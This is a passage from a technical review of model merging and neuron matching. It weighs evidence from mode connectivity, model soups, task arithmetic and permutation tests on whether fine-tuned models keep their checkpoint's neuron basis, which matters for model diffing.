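|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

Distance probably doesn't explain why the fine-tuned runs have no barrier between them. On clipart, they are much closer together than the runs from random weights. But on CheXpert the two distances are similar, at 200 and 255, and still only the runs from random weights have a barrier between them.

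The distances also show that fine-tuning runs move partly in the same direction. If two runs on clipart each moved 157 from the checkpoint in perpendicular directions, they would end up 222 apart. The actual distance is 178, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.36 between the two movements.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. The columns run from the first layer to the last of the network's four main blocks.

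| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: two fine-tuned runs | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert: fine-tuned run and checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| CheXpert: two runs from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Clipart: two fine-tuned runs | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Clipart: fine-tuned run and checkpoint | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
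| Clipart: two runs from random weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuned runs have more features in common than runs from random weights. This is not direct evidence of a shared basis, because CKA gives the same score however the neurons are ordered or rotated. The scores near zero are surprisingly low, because Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed CKA for comparing networks in 2019, found that it reliably identifies corresponding layers in separately trained networks. The ranking of the pairs is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures. In the last block, even two fine-tuned runs score only 0.16 and 0.12, so their features can differ a lot without a barrier.

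The DomainNet sources share the same 345 classes, so Neyshabur and colleagues could also interpolate between networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They took this to suggest that all their fine-tuned networks lie in one basin.

### Early language models

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested T5-base, an early language model from Google. Their two main tasks were MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test. They fine-tuned pairs of copies that differed either in data order or in the random noise added to the checkpoint's weights before fine-tuning. In both cases, loss stayed low along the line between the copies after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. It also stayed low between copies trained on separate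 halves of MNLI, so the copies don't need to have seen the same examples. Connectivity got worse when one copy trained for longer than the other.

The results were different for adapters, which are small modules that developers insert into a checkpoint and train without changing the checkpoint's weights. Performance dropped only slightly between two adapters with the same random starting values, but it dropped a lot when the starting values differed. Qin and colleagues suspect the cause is the small number of trained weights, about 2.4% of the number in full fine-tuning. Symmetry is another possible explanation. The order of an adapter's hidden neurons depends on its random starting values, so a shared checkpoint doesn't align them, just as it doesn't align the separate matrices of two LoRA runs. Matching the adapters' neurons before averaging would test this.

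Qin and colleagues also looked for the point in pretraining at which the barrier disappears. They pretrained another language model, RoBERTa-base, from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies from successive checkpoints on MNLI. As with the image classifiers, the barrier disappeared early in pretraining. From 6,250 steps onwards, they saw no drop between the copies. Reaching that point took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor.

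When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and the other on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if film reviews are positive, each copy performed near chance on the other's task. They call such models disconnected. Disconnected models need not have a barrier between them, since a model can gradually lose one skill along the line while gaining the other. After 60,000 steps of pretraining, they found no stretch of the line where performance was poor on both tasks.

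Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 36 datasets. They grouped the models by training dataset with 98% accuracy using only the directions of the task vectors. Ordinary distances between the models gave no clear groups. They then interpolated between models trained on the same dataset, on two datasets for the same task, and on different tasks. In all three cases, the average loss along the line was about the same as at the ends or lower. Random mixtures of several models also did well, which suggests that the low-loss region includes the space between these lines. Performance quickly worsened past either end of a line.

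Gueta and colleagues used a more lenient test than usual because they trained a new output layer for every interpolated model before measuring its loss. A new output layer can compensate for a rotation or shrinkage of the model's final activations, which would otherwise add to the barrier. It cannot repair damage in the layers below, so the result is still evidence that those layers work in the interpolated models.

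### From a checkpoint to its own descendant

Most of these experiments connect two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, but model diffing usually compares a fine-tuned model with the checkpoint itself. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports results from interpolating between the weights of an image classifier with no task-specific training and those of its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and five test sets with different kinds of images, some interpolated models were more accurate than both of the originals.

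Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested two pairs of more recent language models in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. The first pair is the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version reasons at length before answering. In the second pair, one model descends directly from the other, since DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks at different points on the line.

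| Pair | Start | 30% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct to Thinking | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.2% | 67.3% |

Neither average falls below its starting value on the way, and accuracy at five of the six intermediate points is higher than a straight line between the ends would predict. The first pair at 30% is the exception, at about 0.3 percentage points below that line. Results on individual benchmarks are less smooth. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the halfway mixture of the second pair scores 20%, which matches the weaker end and is below the roughly 32% that a straight line would predict. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this could be noise.

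Yang and colleagues also report that the weights of the two Qwen3-4B models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, and they conclude from this that the models are linearly connected. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because models with similar weights can still have a loss barrier between them. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, weights of equal norm still differ by 14% of that norm.

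### Larger models have wider basins

A model that tolerates larger changes to its weights should also be easier to average with other models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured this tolerance by adding random noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost the same up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. This flat region was larger in larger models and widened during pretraining. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had no clear flat region, and its scores declined smoothly.

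The basin's floor is flat partly because Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, so a model could become less certain without losing points. With scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to answers, the landscape was smooth and had no sharp-edged basin.

Fine-tuning also doesn't move weights at random. Chen and colleagues found directions in which a very small step destroyed every ability they tested. The basin along the line from Qwen2.5-7B towards its official long-context version looked much as it did in random directions. It was narrower towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Safety collapsed quickly on the line towards a model trained for ten steps on harmful requests, but the other abilities survived.

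Their own mathematical guarantee shows how much the direction matters. Suppose a model has a safety score of 0.9, averaged over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d in any direction, the averaged score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/0.003)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This lower bound falls to 0.5 when d is about 0.004. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise alone covers a distance of about 250. So a model can withstand a very long random step while the guarantee covers only a tiny step in the worst direction. A wide basin of this kind makes a low-loss line between siblings more likely, but someone still has to check the line itself.

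### An observation, not a theorem

Some later papers treat the absence of a barrier as settled theory. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem, credited to Neyshabur and colleagues, that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint remain in its basin, even on different tasks or with different training settings. Neyshabur and colleagues observed this in one architecture on four image datasets but did not prove it. Yang and colleagues then derive linear connectivity for all such models by assuming that the basin is approximately convex. This assumes nearly everything they need to prove, because convexity means that a straight line between any two points in the basin stays inside it.

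Song and Zheng credit Frankle and colleagues with showing that models fine-tuned from a shared start can be interpolated, but all the copies in that study continued training on the original data. Crisostomi more accurately describes the work as a finding about standard vision models. Juneja and colleagues, and later Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, found barriers between some models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, so a shared checkpoint does not guarantee a low-loss line.

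### What a flat line implies about the basis

Flat loss along the line between two models is good evidence against a large basis mismatch. When two transformers' neurons are in unrelated orders and their residual streams have unrelated orientations, averaging the weights usually ruins performance, as it did for the separately trained Pythia models. If the average of two fine-tuned models works as well as the originals, most of their important neurons and directions must correspond. The main known exception is the very wide, low-rank networks that Ito and colleagues studied, where the two models mostly use different neurons.

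A barrier is weaker evidence that two models have different bases, because models with the same basis can also have a barrier between them if they have learned computations that don't combine when their weights are interpolated.

A flat line can also hide a small mismatch. Swapping two neurons that do nearly the same job hardly changes the average, and neither does swapping a few unimportant neurons among thousands. Rotations are a greater concern for model diffing. Suppose two transformers are identical except that one has its residual stream rotated by an angle φ in every plane. One matrix W writes to the stream and another matrix V reads from it, so the rotated model has WR and RᵀV in their place. Halfway between the two models, the combined effect of writing and reading is

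W · ½(I + R) · ½(I + Rᵀ) · V = cos²(φ/2) · WV

For a rotation of 10 degrees, cos²(φ/2) is 0.992, so averaging shrinks the signal passing from W to V by only 0.8%, which would barely affect the loss. But subtracting one model's activations from the other's leaves a difference of 2 sin(φ/2), or 17% of their length, even though the two models compute the same function. Fine-tuning often changes activations by less than that, so models whose bases match well enough for averaging may still be too misaligned to compare by subtracting activations.

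## What do model soups and task arithmetic show?

Model merging uses a shared basis. Model soups average the weights of models fine-tuned for the same task, and task arithmetic adds or subtracts task vectors. Both methods combine weights at the same position in different models without checking that those weights serve the same function, so merging also tests whether the positions correspond.

### Averaging dozens of models

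Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the version that scores best on held-out data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the versions' weights instead in *Model soups* (2022). A uniform soup includes all the versions. A greedy soup starts with the best version and adds each of the others, from best to worst, only if doing so doesn't lower the average's accuracy on the held-out data.

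Their main experiment used CLIP, an image model that OpenAI pretrained to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings, including learning rate and training length. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models. The table also includes an ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their outputs. The last column gives the average accuracy on five test sets with different kinds of images, such as sketches.

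| Method | ImageNet | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The ensemble is a useful comparison because averaging outputs doesn't require a shared basis. The uniform soup, which averages the weights of the same models, is only 1.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet and slightly more accurate on the other test sets. This would be very unlikely if the 72 models had their neurons in unrelated orders. The average of 72 perpendicular weight vectors of equal length is only 1/√72, or about 12%, as long as each vector. But a few shuffled models could go unnoticed in a uniform soup, because each would make up only 1/72 of the average.

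The greedy soup's win over the best single model is weaker evidence, because the procedure rejects any model that lowers the average's held-out accuracy, but it does show that the remaining models can be combined. From 12 fine-tuned versions of ALIGN, a similar model from Google, the procedure kept five and gained 0.5 percentage points. From 58 versions of ViT-G, a very large vision transformer, it kept 14 and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the version with the best held-out score. Those 14 differed in learning rate, loss function and how the training images were altered, so models don't need identical fine-tuning settings to average well.

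### Soups that failed

Wortsman and colleagues also found barriers between CLIP models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, mainly at high learning rates. A rate of 0.0001 was already too high. At such rates, ensembles did better than soups, so the models' outputs were still useful to combine even though their weights did not average well. Four of the 58 ViT-G models used sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights. Adding models trained with different perturbations on each processor greatly reduced the soup's accuracy, but adding models trained with synchronised perturbations did not.

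The worst failures were in language models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of BERT and T5 on four text tasks, 32 times for each combination. No uniform soup beat the best single model, and some soups were useless:

| Model and task | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.8 | 15.8 | 88.8 |
| BERT-large, SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.2 | 50.8 | 92.3 |
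| T5-large, CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 61.7 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| T5-large, SST-2 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |

The CoLA score is a correlation, so 0 is no better than guessing. Both T5-large soups came from the same checkpoint, yet one collapsed and the other lost almost nothing, so the checkpoint alone does not determine the outcome. Part of the reason may be the learning rates, which were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 0.001, with about a third above 0.0001. Some of the 32 models may also have been poor before averaging, and including a broken model harms the average regardless of how its neurons are ordered.

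### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models fine-tuned for different tasks. To give a checkpoint with weights θ₀ two new skills, they added the task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, the weight changes from the two fine-tuning runs. To remove a behavior, they fine-tuned the checkpoint to show more of it and then subtracted the resulting task vector τ:

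Addition: θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

Negation: θ = θ₀ − λτ

The scale λ is chosen using held-out data. When λ is ½, adding the two task vectors to the shared checkpoint gives the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. Larger values move the result past that average, farther from the checkpoint.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested adding task vectors on CLIP with eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. Adding a pair of task vectors produced one model for both tasks, which on average kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. The best model made by adding all eight task vectors kept 91.2%.

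"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tests negation by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the task vector from the original model reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on WikiText-103 rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The small rise in perplexity is weak evidence of a shared basis, because models tolerate many small changes to their weights. The fall in toxicity is stronger evidence, because it depended on the task vector's direction. A random vector with the same size in each layer changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

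Crisostomi explains why adding task vectors works by showing that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient. After a single step of gradient descent, each task vector is exactly −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where η is the learning rate and Lₜ is the loss on task t. Their sum is then the step that would train the checkpoint on all the tasks at once. The gradients can be added because they all refer to the same neurons in the same order.

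Negation is also more sensitive to a basis mismatch than averaging, because it moves away from the fine-tuned model instead of towards it. In the two-neuron example, networks A and B compute the same function with their neurons swapped. The task vector from A to B therefore contains no new skill, and subtracting it from A should not change the output. But at a fraction a of the way from A to B, the output is (1 − 2a)²x. Subtracting the whole task vector corresponds to a = −1, which changes the output from x to 9x.

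The same is true of rotations. If fine-tuning did nothing but rotate the residual stream by an angle φ in every plane, then subtracting λτ would multiply the signal between two layers by

1 + 2λ(1 + λ)(1 − cos φ)

For a rotation of 10 degrees, negation increases the signal by 6% at λ = 1 and by 1.7% at λ = 0.4, whereas averaging shrinks it by 0.8%. Because these changes are small, even a successful negation rules out only large rotations.

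### Edits must not interfere

Linear mode connectivity only requires the loss to stay low between two models. Task arithmetic also requires each edit to leave the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. For two tasks with no inputs in common, a model f has this property if

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for inputs x from task 1
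- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) for inputs x from task 2
- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for all other inputs

Here α₁ and α₂ are the scales of the two edits. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure a model's error as the share of each task's inputs on which adding the other task's edit changes the prediction, summed over the two tasks. In CLIP, this error was small near the checkpoint and grew when the scales rose above 1.

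Task vectors can interfere even in a model with no hidden neurons to misalign, such as y = ux₁ + vx₂ with both weights starting at zero. Task 1 has the single input (1, 0) with target 1, and gradient descent learns the weights (1, 0). Task 2 has the single input (1, 1) with target −1, and gradient descent learns (−½, −½). Adding the two task vectors gives the weights (½, −½), so the model outputs ½ on task 1 instead of 1, and 0 on task 2 instead of −1. Training on both tasks together would have found the weights (1, −2), which solve both.

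The two tasks interfere because they both use x₁, and their task vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.71. In this model, perpendicular task vectors would not interfere. Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP's task vectors are typically close to perpendicular, with higher similarities between related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suspect that adding task vectors works because the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

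According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), disentanglement can come either from the checkpoint or from the way the task vectors are made. The same checkpoint can therefore produce task vectors that combine well and others that don't, even if all the fine-tuned models share its basis.

### Do the activations combine too?

The experiments so far judge a merged model by its outputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at its activations, which makes their work more relevant to model diffing. Let h(θ) be the activations of some layer in a model with weights θ. Two models have cross-task linearity if, in every layer and for every a between 0 and 1,

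h((1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂) ≈ (1 − a)h(θ₁) + a·h(θ₂)

Interpolating the weights has nearly the same effect as interpolating the activations. This is not true in the two-neuron example, where the two networks' activations for the input 3 average to (1.5, 1.5), but the network with averaged weights has activations of (0, 0).

Zhou and colleagues compared the direction and length of the two sides of the formula. They used small image classifiers fine-tuned on different tasks, and the CLIP and T5 models from the work on soups and task arithmetic. The directions nearly matched, and the ratio of the lengths was close to 1. The two fine-tuned models' own activations often pointed in clearly different directions, so the result was not trivial. It also held for models that perform unequally on the same task and are therefore not linearly mode connected.

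More pretraining brought the two sides closer, as did fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks and the number of passes through the fine-tuning data mattered less. Zhou and colleagues also derived a bound on the gap for a network with a single output. Halfway between the models, the bound is K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²/8 plus smaller terms. The main term has the same form as Song and Zheng's bound on the loss, but K is now the largest curvature of the output.

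Cross-task linearity is good evidence against shuffled neurons, but it can miss a small rotation of the residual stream, as can a flat loss along the line between two models. Interpolation acts linearly on the matrices that write to the stream, so a first layer's contribution is exactly the average of the two models' contributions, whatever the angle of rotation. Only the layers that read from the stream receive a slightly weaker signal.

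Zhou and colleagues also averaged the activations of two fine-tuned CLIP models after the ninth block and fed the result into the remaining layers of the checkpoint. Researchers who stitch networks together this way usually train a linear layer to translate between them, but this experiment used none. The stitched model could do both tasks, whereas the activations of either fine-tuned model alone supported only its own task. The checkpoint's later layers can evidently use the fine-tuned models' activations directly. Stitching is a much stricter test than averaging weights, because a rotation of 10 degrees in one of the fine-tuned models would change the activations it supplies by 17% of their length.

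They also subtracted activations, as model diffing does. In a larger CLIP model, they computed the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the checkpoint's at the nineteenth block, then subtracted it from the checkpoint's activations there. As they scaled up the task vector, accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell sharply while accuracy on the pretraining task stayed nearly constant. If the difference had mostly reflected a change of basis, subtracting it should have lowered both accuracies. They left large language models to later work, so this evidence does not yet cover the models that model diffing usually compares.

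Edits can interfere even when cross-task linearity holds. Zhou and colleagues argue that cross-task linearity roughly implies weight disentanglement, assuming that the property carries over from pairs of models to larger groups. But their result only splits the output into one term for each task. Disentanglement also requires each task's term to vanish on the other tasks' inputs, which their result does not establish. For example, the model y = ux₁ + vx₂ has perfect cross-task linearity, but its two edits still interfere.

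### What a successful merge proves

A successful merge, like a flat loss curve between two models, is strong evidence that most of the models' important neurons and directions correspond. The evidence is stronger when the merged model gains skills that the checkpoint lacks. A merge can look harmless simply because it changes little, since any merged model turns back into the checkpoint as λ approaches zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that adding all eight task vectors to a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, raised its average accuracy on the eight image tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%.

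Very wide, low-rank networks remain an exception, and results from selected models can also mislead. Ilharco and colleagues tried adding task vectors from 427 publicly available T5-base models to their own fine-tuned models. They used held-out data to pick the best ones, which raised the average score on four tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. This shows that some models from unrelated developers can be combined without alignment, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the 427.

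### Why a failed merge proves little

A failed merge can have causes other than a basis mismatch, and interference between edits is probably the most common. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues provide a clean way to see how much damage interference can do. They replaced CLIP with its linear approximation around the checkpoint:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

and then fine-tuned this linear model. Each weight's effect on the output is now fixed, so no neuron can change its role and no direction can rotate. Adding the weight changes is exactly the same as adding the output changes. Yet when they added all eight task vectors, the linear version of ViT-B/32 kept only 85.4% of the separate models' accuracy. The whole loss must come from interference. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 76.5%, and the difference between the two does not reveal whether any of the further loss comes from a mismatch.

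In the same study, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, using identical starting weights for every run. The separate models reached an average accuracy of 48.5%, but the sum of their task vectors reached 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Neurons may well have taken on different roles in different runs, but the linear version also failed, and its neurons could not change roles. Its accuracy fell from 27.8% for the separate models to 3.8% for the sum. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining.

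In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked why some updates to a model still work after merging and others don't. They define an update's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen groups of other updates. In one experiment, they tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities, and it got 824 wrong. For each of these 824, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer.

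The 639 were not all equally likely to survive a merge, since their scores varied in a way that chance alone would not explain. The best predictor was how close the original model already was to the right answer, measured by the gap in probability between its preferred answer and the correct one. The size of the weight change predicted almost nothing (rank correlation of about 0.1). One plausible reason is that merging weakens every update, and a weakened update can still correct an answer that was nearly right.

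A basis mismatch cannot explain these differences. The adapters changed only one matrix in a single layer, the matrix U in the gated MLP formula. Reordering the neurons requires moving the columns of U together with the columns of the gate matrix G and the rows of the output matrix D, but G and D stayed frozen. The adapters therefore could not reorder neurons or rotate the residual stream, and many still failed to merge.

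Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern among 81 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Merging reduced performance less on tasks that the original model already did well. Here update size mattered somewhat, since the least mergeable group had clearly larger weight changes than the others. In the question-answering experiment, the most mergeable adapters did equally well whichever group they were merged with, so mergeability seems to depend mainly on the update itself. Most of this evidence comes from LoRA, but smaller tests with full fine-tuning showed the same trends.

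These predictors also suggest diagnosing a failed merge between two fully fine-tuned models by matching their neurons and rotating their residual streams into agreement. This alignment should repair much of the damage if the cause is a basis mismatch, but make little difference if the edits interfere.

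## Have the neurons been matched directly?

Running a matching algorithm on two related models tests for a shared basis more directly than loss curves or merges, which give only indirect evidence through the performance of an averaged or edited model. If fine-tuning has left the neurons in place, the algorithm should return the identity permutation, which pairs each neuron with the one at the same position in the other model.

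### Two versions of RoBERTa

The cleanest result is in an appendix to *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022). The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on two different emotion-classification datasets and measured the distance between every pair of weight vectors in corresponding MLP layers of the two models. Vectors with the same index were much closer than the rest, and the best matching was exactly the identity. They checked both MLP matrices, the first with one vector per hidden neuron and the second with one per coordinate of the residual stream.

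Finding that each neuron matches itself means little unless the method can detect a shuffle. *Find the Lady* (2023) tested this by shuffling the neurons of a trained layer, then recovering their original positions by pairing each neuron with the one whose weights had the highest cosine similarity. This works because the neurons in the layer have clearly different weights.

When RoBERTa's neurons were matched by their activations instead of their weights, the best permutation was no longer the identity, and applying it before merging made the merged model far worse than a plain average. The experimenters didn't explain the discrepancy. A likely cause is that they scored each pair of neurons by the raw product of their activations, which depends on how large the activations are as well as on when they occur. Suppose neuron 1 always outputs 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, while neuron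 2 always outputs 2 in both. Keeping the neurons in place scores 1·3 + 2·2 = 7, but swapping them scores 1·2 + 2·3 = 8. The algorithm therefore swaps the neurons, even though the only change is that neuron 1's output is larger.

### A test on 210 pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues turned matching into a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. For a gated MLP, the test has four steps:

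1. Take the matrix U from the same layer of both models and compute the cosine similarity between every neuron's weights in one model and every neuron's weights in the other.
2. Solve the linear assignment problem to find the one-to-one matching π with the highest total similarity.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between π and the identity. For h neurons it is r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).
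4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability that a random permutation would agree with the identity at least this well, and combine the p-values of all layers into one.

In a layer of four neurons, matching each neuron to the one in the same position gives r = 1, and swapping the last two gives r = 0.8. Random permutations give values around 0. The p-values are exact because every permutation is equally likely when the two models are independent. A second version of the test compares the neurons' activations on random tokens instead of their weights. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations.

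The test would miss a fine-tuned model if someone had shuffled its neurons after fine-tuning. This is a weakness for detecting copied models, which was Zhu and colleagues' main purpose, but it is useful here because a low p-value shows that the neurons have kept their order.

They applied the test to 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of these, both models descend from the same pretrained model. All 69 had p-values at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that the standard 64-bit format can hold at full precision. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

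| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Shared checkpoint? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, the previous generation | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
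| Llemma 7B | Yes | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the most demanding of these cases. Zhu and colleagues describe it as Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's own pretraining. *Llemma* (2023) reports only 200 billion tokens for the 7B model, but that counts only the training that started from Code Llama. Meta had built Code Llama from Llama 2 (*Code Llama*, 2023), so the other 550 billion tokens would have to come from that earlier stage.

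Comparing the models' outputs is a poor way to tell which of them share a basis. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token predictions, and those of both Code Llama and Llemma differ more from Llama 2's than the unrelated LLaMA 7B's do.

Training on the same data does not put neurons in the same order either. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and a different data order. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens of training, the p-values computed from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82.

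A cruder test also covers the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues made 99 copies of one model in each pair, randomly reordering the MLP neurons and the coordinates of the stream, and measured how far each copy's weights were from the other model's. In the related pairs, the original was closer to the other model than any of the copies were, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies.

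### What a tiny p-value leaves open

A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ rules out chance, but it doesn't show that every neuron kept its place. Each MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, so even a weak correlation is overwhelming evidence against a random order. If a share q of the neurons match themselves and the rest are matched at random, the correlation r is about q. An r of 0.065 in each of the 32 layers is enough for a combined p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The test would therefore give the same result whether 7% of the neurons or all of them had kept their places.

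The rank correlation also stays high when neurons are matched to others with nearby indices, although neighbouring indices have no special relationship in an MLP. If fine-tuning swapped neuron 1 with neuron 2, neuron 3 with neuron 4 and so on, no neuron would match itself, but r would still be above 0.9999999. The share of neurons with π(i) = i would be more informative for model diffing, and it can be computed directly from the π that the second step of the test already produces.

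*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also uses linear assignment to identify related models. Its method correctly classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs across six kinds of post-training, which shows that the weights of related models still correspond after such training. The result is weaker evidence about whether the neurons stay in the same order, because the assignment step is meant to cancel out any reordering.

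### How many neurons could have moved?

The size of the weight change limits how large the missing share can be. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruct versions, which developers post-train to follow instructions. Post-training changes nearly everything, including all 291 weight tensors in Llama-3.1-8B, but the changes are small. Wang computed the cosine similarity and relative displacement of each weight matrix and averaged them over each transformer block.

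A displacement d limits how many neurons an algorithm can match to a different neuron. If a layer's neurons have equal length and are perpendicular, a different matching can beat the identity only if the neurons it reassigns have moved by at least 0.71 of their length on average. This limit comes from the half-distance condition. The reassigned share is therefore at most 2d². The last column applies this formula to Wang's average displacements.

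| Base and instruct pair | Cosine similarity | Average displacement | Most neurons that could match another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | above 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.007% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | above 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | above 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | above 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.5% |
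| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991 to 0.995 | 0.110 | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990 to 0.995 | 0.156 | 4.9% |

By this estimate, at least 95% of the neurons match themselves even in the pair that moved furthest. The real share is probably much higher, because the limit assumes that all of the movement carries a few neurons directly towards each other's positions. However, swapping neurons with similar weights or small weights adds little to the displacement, so a few of either kind could have traded places unnoticed.

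Wang's figures are also less precise than they look. The abstract puts the displacement below 0.13, but the last row of the table exceeds that. A second table, covering three pairs, gives averages of 0.016 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B, where the first gives 0.006 and 0.156. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture. The second table also gives the largest displacement of any single matrix in Llama-3.2-1B as 0.192, which would allow up to 7% of the neurons in that matrix to match another neuron.

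For some older models, the displacement does not settle the question. The instruct version of the first Gemma-2B is 0.610 away from its base model, and at that distance the formula allows 74% of the neurons to match another, so only an actual matching could settle it. The same is true of the Qwen models for code and mathematics, which went through continued pretraining and are much less similar to their base models.

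### Shuffling the neurons on purpose

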